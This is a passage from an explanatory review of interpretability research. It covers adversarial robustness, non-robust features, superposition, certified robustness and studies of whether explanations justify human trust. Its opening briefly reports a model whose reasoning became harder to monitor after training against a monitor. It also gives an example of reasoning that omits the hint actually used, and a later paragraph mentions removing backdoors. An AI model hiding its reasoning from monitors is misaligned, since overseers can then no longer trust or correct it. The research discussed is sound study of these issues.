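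Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The quantity they want to increase is the mutual information between the reasoning C and the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. This was tried on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one because it had been trained against a monitor, and all three improved.

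More informative reasoning is not necessarily more faithful. For example, a model that used a hint might write "each option I checked points to B" and then answer B. This reasoning predicts the answer perfectly but leaves out the hint.

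## Whether interpretability and robustness go together

An invisible change to a photograph can fool a network even when we have a perfectly faithful explanation of that network. Many researchers still expect interpretability and robustness to support each other, since a network that ignores invisible changes may have to rely on features people can see. This expectation combines three claims that can be true or false independently: that robust networks are easier to explain, that making a network easier to explain makes it more robust, and that explanations stay much the same when the input changes slightly.

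### How small changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one does this for handwritten digits, which have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.02. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1. If she lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, every change pushes the score down, by a total of

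784 × 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 1.57

If a score of 1 means a 73% probability that the digit is a 7, the attack reduces the probability to 36%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, which helps explain why noise does much less harm than an attack. With weights of equal size, they would typically shift the score by only 0.1 × 0.02 × √784, or about 0.06.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable for a similar reason, because they behave almost linearly near any one input. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output or the loss is to each pixel, then takes the place of the weights.

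### Adversarial training

The most successful defence has been adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst changes an attacker could make:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y the right answer for image x, and δ a change to the image no larger than ε. For each batch of images, the training program first searches for the changes that increase the loss L most. This search usually follows the gradient for several steps, which makes training much slower. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

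In a linear classifier, the worst change of up to ε per pixel reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Robust training therefore favors removing any weight whose pixel adds less to the margin than such a change can subtract. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, saw this in linear classifiers trained to tell fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the answer, while the robust one did not use them.

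They found something similar in deep networks. Gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, but those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. When the researchers made large adversarial changes to an image, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original for an ordinary network, but often like a member of another class for a robust one.

Robustness lowered accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss can be unavoidable. In their example, one strong feature matches the right answer 95% of the time, and many weak features are each barely better than a guess. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is right about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who moves each feature by 0.06 toward the wrong answer reverses that average, so a classifier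 that uses it will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this example, no classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy can exceed 19% under attack, however much training data it has.

The theorem is about an invented dataset, and adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. It improved accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples, but reduced it on the full datasets.

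Robust networks have improved since 2018 but are still far from secure. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four strong robust networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The best correctly classified 79.7% of unaltered photographs, but only 62.3% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, about 1.6% of its range.

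### Features people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people cannot see. With y equal to +1 or −1 and a feature f that averages zero, the feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed change:

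average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature.

To show that such features exist, the researchers started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They slightly altered each training image so that an ordinary network would put it in a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat" while still looking like a dog. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

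The alterations might have leaked a little visible information about the new label, so in another version the researchers gave every image of a class the same wrong label. Visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The researchers also built a training set that mostly kept the features a robust network used, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network.

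This is strong evidence that some adversarial changes alter information useful for classification. If people cannot see the patterns a network relies on, a faithful map of those patterns will look like noise, and a clearer map must leave some of them out. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers cannot get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people without changing how they train the network.

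The patterns may be less alien than this suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and so may be easier to interpret than the pixel changes make them look.

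### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Geometry explains part of the effect on gradients. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define the alignment between an image x and the gradient g of the network's score as

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

For a linear classifier with two classes and no added constant, this is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which is the smallest change that could alter the answer. Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8). If the classifier's weights are also (0.6, 0.8), the gradient matches the image and the distance is 1. If the weights are (1, 0), the gradient looks less like the image and the distance falls to 0.6.

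Adding a constant to the score breaks the equality, because it moves the boundary without changing the gradient. The nonlinearity of neural networks weakens the link further. When Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on ImageNet, the more robust ones had higher median alignment. But within a single network, the images farthest from the boundary were not noticeably better aligned. On handwritten digits, alignment and distance from the boundary were closely related image by image, but median alignment stopped rising once the networks were robust enough.

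*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with an independent estimate of the directions in which images become more typical of the data. The similarity between the two increased with robustness up to a point, then declined. On ImageNet, excessively robust networks also lost accuracy.

A picture that resembles the input is not necessarily a good explanation, as the outlines from guided backpropagation showed. Gradients, however, do measure how sensitive the network is to each pixel, and adversarial training changes the network so that they are easier to read. But a gradient that outlines a dog does not explain how the network tells dogs from wolves. Alignment can also miss part of an explanation. When a digit's background is black, its pixels are zero, so showing that a missing stroke mattered does not increase a map's alignment with the image.

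### Whether robust networks see as people do

Clear gradients led some researchers to the bolder idea that robust networks recognise things much as people do. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warned that the evidence for this was mostly pictures of what the networks had learned. Reznik and colleagues tested the idea against people's choices.

Researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. One classifier might label a picture a lion and the other label it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another.

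| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The figures in the last column are less bad than they look. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each person had to agree with exactly one of them, and the four figures had to average 50%. More important, no classifier did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculate that a classifier that matched human judgement would have scored over 85%.

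A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted attacks agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

These pictures are unusual, and adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only near its training images. Robust networks could still be somewhat more like people than ordinary networks are. But the result means that a developer cannot infer from a high robustness score that a network draws the line between two categories where people would.

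### Penalising sensitivity

The evidence so far suggests that making a network more robust makes it more readable. Safety arguments usually depend on the reverse, that explaining a network helps make it robust rather than only revealing that it isn't. The linear digit classifier shows that readability is not enough, because anyone can inspect its 784 weights, yet tiny changes to the input can still change its answer.

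Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to get both properties at once by adding a penalty to the loss:

L(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

The second term is the squared size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the linear example, halving every entry of the gradient would halve the attacker's shift from 1.57 to about 0.78.

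On three datasets of letters and digits, the penalised networks had smoother gradients and did well against adversarial examples made to fool other networks. When the changes to the images were large, they usually did better than adversarially trained networks. They seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights, but the successful attacks often altered a digit so that people could also mistake it for another.

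The method now works much better than that early result suggested. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applied a gradient penalty to a modern image classifier and tested it on ImageNet with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The classifier got 51.58% of images right under attack, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarially trained classifier at the time. It therefore reached about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples.

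Neither result shows that interpretability causes robustness. The penalty directly reduces the network's sensitivity to its input, and lower sensitivity can produce both smoother gradients and better resistance to attacks. A better experiment would make a network more readable in some other way and then measure its robustness. Etmann and colleagues suggest rewarding alignment directly, but they point out that their formula also penalises large gradients, so a gain in robustness might come from that penalty instead.

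Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, described earlier, came closer to such a test for distribution shift, and the result was mostly negative.

### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

Superposition offers a more specific reason why the same change might make a network both clearer and more robust. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap. In the earlier example with two neurons, the direction for a ring on the stem was (0.6, 0.8), and the direction for wood grain was (0, 1). Their overlap is

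0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

If the features for wood grain and a ring overlap by 0.8, adding wood grain with a strength of 0.5 raises the reading for a ring by 0.4, although no ring has appeared. Overlaps in a large network can be much smaller, but an attacker can use many at once. If 200 features each overlap with the ring by 0.05, raising all of them by 0.1 increases the reading by 1. Ordinary photographs rarely activate so many features in the combination needed to do this.

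Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were present in the data. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness seem to affect each other in these networks.

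For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to change superposition directly in that network. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. The error was lower for more robust versions of the network, which suggests less superposition. But adversarial training may make a network discard non-robust features, leaving fewer to represent. Superposition would then fall as a by-product, and this reduction need not be what made the network robust.

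Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition more directly. They trained small networks to say which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, and forced the information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They knew the directions of the features, so they could calculate the best attack in advance. A standard search program found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

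The experiment also suggests that attacks transfer between networks because the networks arrange their features similarly. An attack on one network fooled another 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, but only 5% of the time when the data did not determine the arrangement.

This complicates Ilyas and colleagues' account. In the small networks, every part of the input was genuine evidence for some class, and the vulnerability came from how the network compressed the input. Vulnerability can therefore come from the representation as well as from brittle patterns in the data, and a real network may have both problems.

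Stevinson and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers when they narrowed the last layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, overlaps between the class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks on the wider networks still succeeded, so removing the forced overlap at that layer did not make them robust. The researchers call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

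Nobody yet knows how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of large networks. Cammarata's argument that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition in language models makes the question harder. Superposition lets a network store more than its size would otherwise allow, so if it is the main cause of the vulnerability, making a network robust may unavoidably reduce how much it can store.

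Some defences already act on a network's internal representations. Orgad and colleagues cite latent adversarial training, a 2024 method that changes activations partway through the network, whereas ordinary adversarial training changes the input. It trains the network to behave correctly despite the worst of these changes, and has removed backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and improved robustness. Interpretability research on how networks represent concepts inspired the method, but developers can use it without understanding any of the activations, and the resulting network is not necessarily easier to explain.

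### Explanations that change when the answer does not

An explanation can be fragile even where the network's answer is stable. Suppose a network that classifies mushrooms scores how brown the cap looks and how much wood grain is visible, and outputs the larger score. It answers "edible" if the output is above 0.5. In one photograph, the cap scores 0.80 and the wood 0.79, so the output is 0.80 and the gradient depends entirely on the cap. If a tiny change to the photograph raises the wood score to 0.81, the output becomes 0.81 and the answer is still "edible", but the gradient now depends entirely on the wood.

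The network answers "edible" both times, but the gradient maps would show opposite reasons. Each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at that exact point. Shapley values, measured from a photograph with neither feature, would hardly change. The cap's value would go from 0.405 to 0.40, and the wood's from 0.395 to 0.41.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe a kind of explanation that comes with a guarantee. It is a set of features E such that fixing them guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the other features within a stated region:

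F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within ε of x that has the same values as x for the features in E

An optimal robust explanation is the set that meets this condition and minimizes a chosen measure, such as the number of features. In the example, suppose each feature may change by up to 0.4. Fixing the cap at 0.80 guarantees "edible", so the cap alone is an optimal robust explanation. The wood alone is another, because fixing it at 0.79 guarantees the same answer. An optimal robust explanation may therefore not be unique, and a user who sees only "brown cap" would not learn that the wood was also enough.

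If each feature may change by only 0.2, the cap stays at 0.60 or above and the answer cannot change. The optimal robust explanation is then empty, since no feature has to be fixed. An empty explanation is correct here, but it would be little help to someone who wanted to know why the network's output was "edible".

The guarantee is stronger than that of Anchors, a successor to LIME that also looks for conditions under which a prediction holds. Anchors checks its conditions on a sample of altered inputs, so it may miss exceptions.

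### Proving robustness without an explanation

Formal certification proves that no change within a stated region can alter a network's answer. For the linear digit classifier, the proof takes one line. If the worst attack can lower the score by 1.57, a score of 2 stays above zero, so the answer is safe, while a score of 1 can fall below zero, so the answer is not safe. The proof uses the weights but doesn't require anyone to understand what they mean.

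For a deep network, a program can calculate the lowest and highest value each unit could take and pass these bounds from layer to layer. The bounds are often too wide. If two units both equal a pixel that may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but a program that tracks only each unit's range will calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. Better methods use straight lines to track how units depend on the input.

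Kwiatkowska and Zhang call such a program sound if it never certifies an answer that an allowed change could alter, and complete if it also never returns "unknown". Incomplete programs can handle larger networks, but they fail to certify some safe answers. Complete programs may have to check every combination of uncertain units being on or off, and 30 such units have more than a billion combinations.

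Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, without looking inside the network. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and at least 90% of all noisy copies would get the label "dog", no change to the image smaller than about 0.64 can alter the majority, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The guarantee covers the vote, not the network's answer to a single image, and it holds only with high probability because the program estimates the 90% from a sample.

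A total change of 0.64 is very small for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Spread evenly, it changes each value by less than half of one brightness step out of 255, whereas the attacks in Reznik and colleagues' table allowed four steps. This fits the earlier finding that no defence is yet scalable, provable and strong at once. Chatbots add another difficulty, because someone must first specify which changes of wording should leave the answer the same. If each of 100 words in a prompt has ten acceptable substitutes, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts to cover.

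A certificate can also cover a wrong answer. When a network is in use, nobody knows the right label in advance, so a program can prove only that small changes to the input will not change the predicted label. The original mushroom network might receive a certificate for labelling a death cap on a kitchen table "edible", because it relies on the table and no small change to the pixels removes it. A faithful explanation could expose that mistake, and so could testing the network on a photograph of the same mushroom on moss.

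## Whether explanations produce justified trust

An explanation can save someone from eating a death cap only if they read it, notice the mistake and act on it. It could also do harm if people trust a network more simply because it comes with an explanation. More than half of the practitioners in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues wanted their explanations to increase trust, so it matters whether that trust is deserved.

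### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a way that researchers can test. Under this definition, trust always concerns a contract, an idea that Shen later adopted. A person trusts a system if she believes it will fulfill the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. A loan officer who relies on an automated credit score trusts it to predict repayment, because the bank loses money if the score is wrong. Asking volunteers whether they trust a system with a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because they have nothing to lose.

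Trust in a system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose doctors trust a diagnostic tool because it has a polished display. Their trust is unwarranted, even if the model never fails them, because they would trust the tool just as much with a worse model behind the same display.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system actually reasons and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning. A lay person may be able to follow a small decision tree about a rare disease, but she can't gain intrinsic trust in it if she doesn't know which questions a doctor should ask. Extrinsic trust comes from how the system performs, which people can learn from tests, its record in use or an expert's opinion. Extrinsic trust is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it, as the mushroom network's perfect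 test score illustrates.

An explanation can also make a poor model useful. Suppose a model correctly predicts loan repayment for 90% of salaried applicants but only 10% of self-employed ones. If the two groups are equally large, its accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who learns this pattern from an explanation can follow the model's predictions for salaried applicants, reverse them for self-employed ones, and be right 90% of the time.

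Jacovi and colleagues suggest finding out how much trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. People might notice the change from the system's answers alone, so crediting the explanation also requires a comparison group that doesn't see one. The wolf and husky experiment had no such group.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

According to *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, but often measure reliance by observing what people do. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct advice that they reject.

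Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 70% of its correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. The table compares this with two kinds of explanation. A persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90%. A revealing explanation leads people to accept 90% of the correct advice but only 30% of the wrong advice.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Revealing explanation |
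|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Correct final decisions | 62 | 74 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation increases trust and improves decisions, but it doesn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting all the advice would give even more correct decisions, 80. If the adviser were right in only 40 cases, the same explanation would reduce correct decisions from 46 to 42. An experiment that reports only higher trust or higher accuracy therefore can't show that an explanation improved anyone's judgement.

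For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the advice and u₂ is the person's final estimate. If someone first values a flat at $600,000, sees a model's estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how good the advice was.

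### Readable models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people predicted the prices of New York flats with help from a simple linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat, with its weights either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. All four versions of the model made the same predictions for nearly all the flats.

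People who saw the two-fact model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with hidden weights. They would have gained from following it, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary flats.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Anyone who could see the weights could have worked out why, yet people who saw them corrected the prediction less than people who didn't. The difference, calculated from the reported statistics, was about 0.19 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, it was about 0.34. These effects are fairly small, but they are in the opposite direction from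 what supporters of readable models would expect.

The researchers suspect information overload. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual flats, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The weights seem to have distracted people from the flat itself.

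This is strong evidence that showing lay people a model's weights doesn't automatically help them catch its errors, but weaker evidence about experts. The participants in the first two experiments received $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to study the weights. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma pattern were examining the model itself, whereas these participants were using one to make quick estimates.

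### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI was much more accurate than people in several early experiments that seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with an AI that gave explanations. The AI alone scored 87%. When an AI is that much better than people, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their accuracy, even if it is pure persuasion.

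Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission test questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or an expert. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument.

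On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, higher than either alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either.

This average combines two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly on their own, which may have made the AI's mistakes obvious.

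The law school questions are the closest to how people use chatbots. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at about the same length. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it. A plausible explanation like this gives people a reason to agree with the answer but doesn't help them judge whether it is right.

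Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that argued for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert explanations of this type said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps them decide.

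### When checking is easier than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that accepting wrong advice is often a strategic choice. Someone who checks an AI's answer gains only if the answer is wrong. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth at most 10 cents on average. If a correct answer earns only one cent, checking is worth at most 0.2 cents, and few people would bother.

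Five studies with a total of 731 people tested this idea. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could spot the error.

In the first study, the highlighted path had no clear effect on over-reliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 × 50. The estimated reduction in the largest mazes was 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). People can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check a highlighted path, but a large maze takes much longer to solve, so a path they can check quickly is worth using.

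The form of the explanation mattered too. A list of directions such as "left, left, up" contained the same path as the highlighting, but people who saw it accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer, though the group was too small to show that such explanations always work. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers raised the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents.

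These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but they are weaker evidence for interpretability than they seem. The highlighted path lets people verify the answer, and it would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the exit and someone else had drawn the path. No AI solved the mazes, so the path was not a record of any network's computation. By contrast, a perfectly faithful saliency map can show a doctor which part of a scan the network used without helping her verify its diagnosis.

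### Why studies disagree

Averaged across tasks, the benefit of explanations is small. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, Haag found that people did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but that explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's answers alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average may be too high. The type of explanation made no significant difference on its own.

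An average near zero could still include tasks on which explanations help a lot. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies and finds that all three kinds of explanation improved people's ability to detect deceptive text. Explanations helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people didn't already have. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanations that add the most to what those people know.

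Explanations therefore seem more likely to help when the task is hard for the person, the explanation adds information that bears on whether the answer is right, and checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem. The maze path met all three conditions in the largest mazes. Highlighted words in a short beer review met none of them, since reading the review took about 17 seconds anyway. This pattern fits the available experiments well, but researchers have rarely varied the conditions one at a time outside mazes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) states in its subtitle that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning that people and AI together seldom do better than either alone.

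Explanations don't necessarily improve accuracy, even on hard tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose over the course of the experiment. Most of them would have done better by always accepting the AI's answers, which they had heard were right about 76% of the time. Their main problem was relying on the AI too little, and explanations didn't fix that. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

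Written explanations can also discourage people from checking the evidence. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked non-experts to judge factual claims with help from an AI fact-checker and let them open the evidence behind its verdicts. People used the evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient.

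Checking the evidence only when an explanation looks wrong is a sensible way to save time if bad explanations are easy to spot. But a language model can write a fluent explanation for a false claim, and a reader who sees nothing wrong with the explanation has no reason to check the evidence. For fact-checking, a link to a reliable source may do more to justify trust than a better-written explanation, because the reader can check the claim without relying on the model.

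### Explaining unfavourable court rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied how much trust an explanation can produce. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

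All answers were on a seven-point scale. Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

These are large changes, but the press release does not mention varying how reliable the AI was or whether the ruling was correct. Without that variation, the experiment cannot show that the added trust was warranted, because an explanation that made people trust a good system and a bad one equally would have produced the same results.

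The fall in appeals matters because appeals are one way that courts find their mistakes. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong. If an explanation reduces the share who appeal from 60% to 45%, whether or not the ruling was correct, people will file 12 fewer appeals against correct rulings, which saves everyone time. They will also file three fewer appeals against wrong rulings, and those three people will lose their chance of a correction. An explanation that helped people recognise errors would reduce appeals against correct rulings without reducing appeals against wrong ones.

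Explanations may still be valuable as a way of showing people respect. The researchers found that explanations built trust by making the process seem fairer, and that feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. If people trust a court to treat them with respect, an honest explanation is part of keeping that contract, so some of the added trust could be warranted. That would not justify their greater confidence that the process was reliable. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* similarly distinguishes between how the right to contest a ruling can correct errors and how it respects people's dignity.

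*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people considered human judges fairer than AI ones. The difference seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on doubts about whether the parties could voice their opinions. An explanation that makes an inaccurate system seem thorough could therefore lead people to trust it for the wrong reason.

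Imagining a lost case is also different from losing one. *AI and justice* (2026), an evidence review by the Nuffield Foundation, identified no study of how AI had affected people whose cases it helped to handle in the UK justice system. Researchers could still learn more from imaginary cases if they gave participants the facts, made some of the AI's recommendations wrong, and counted how often participants appealed each kind of ruling with and without an explanation.
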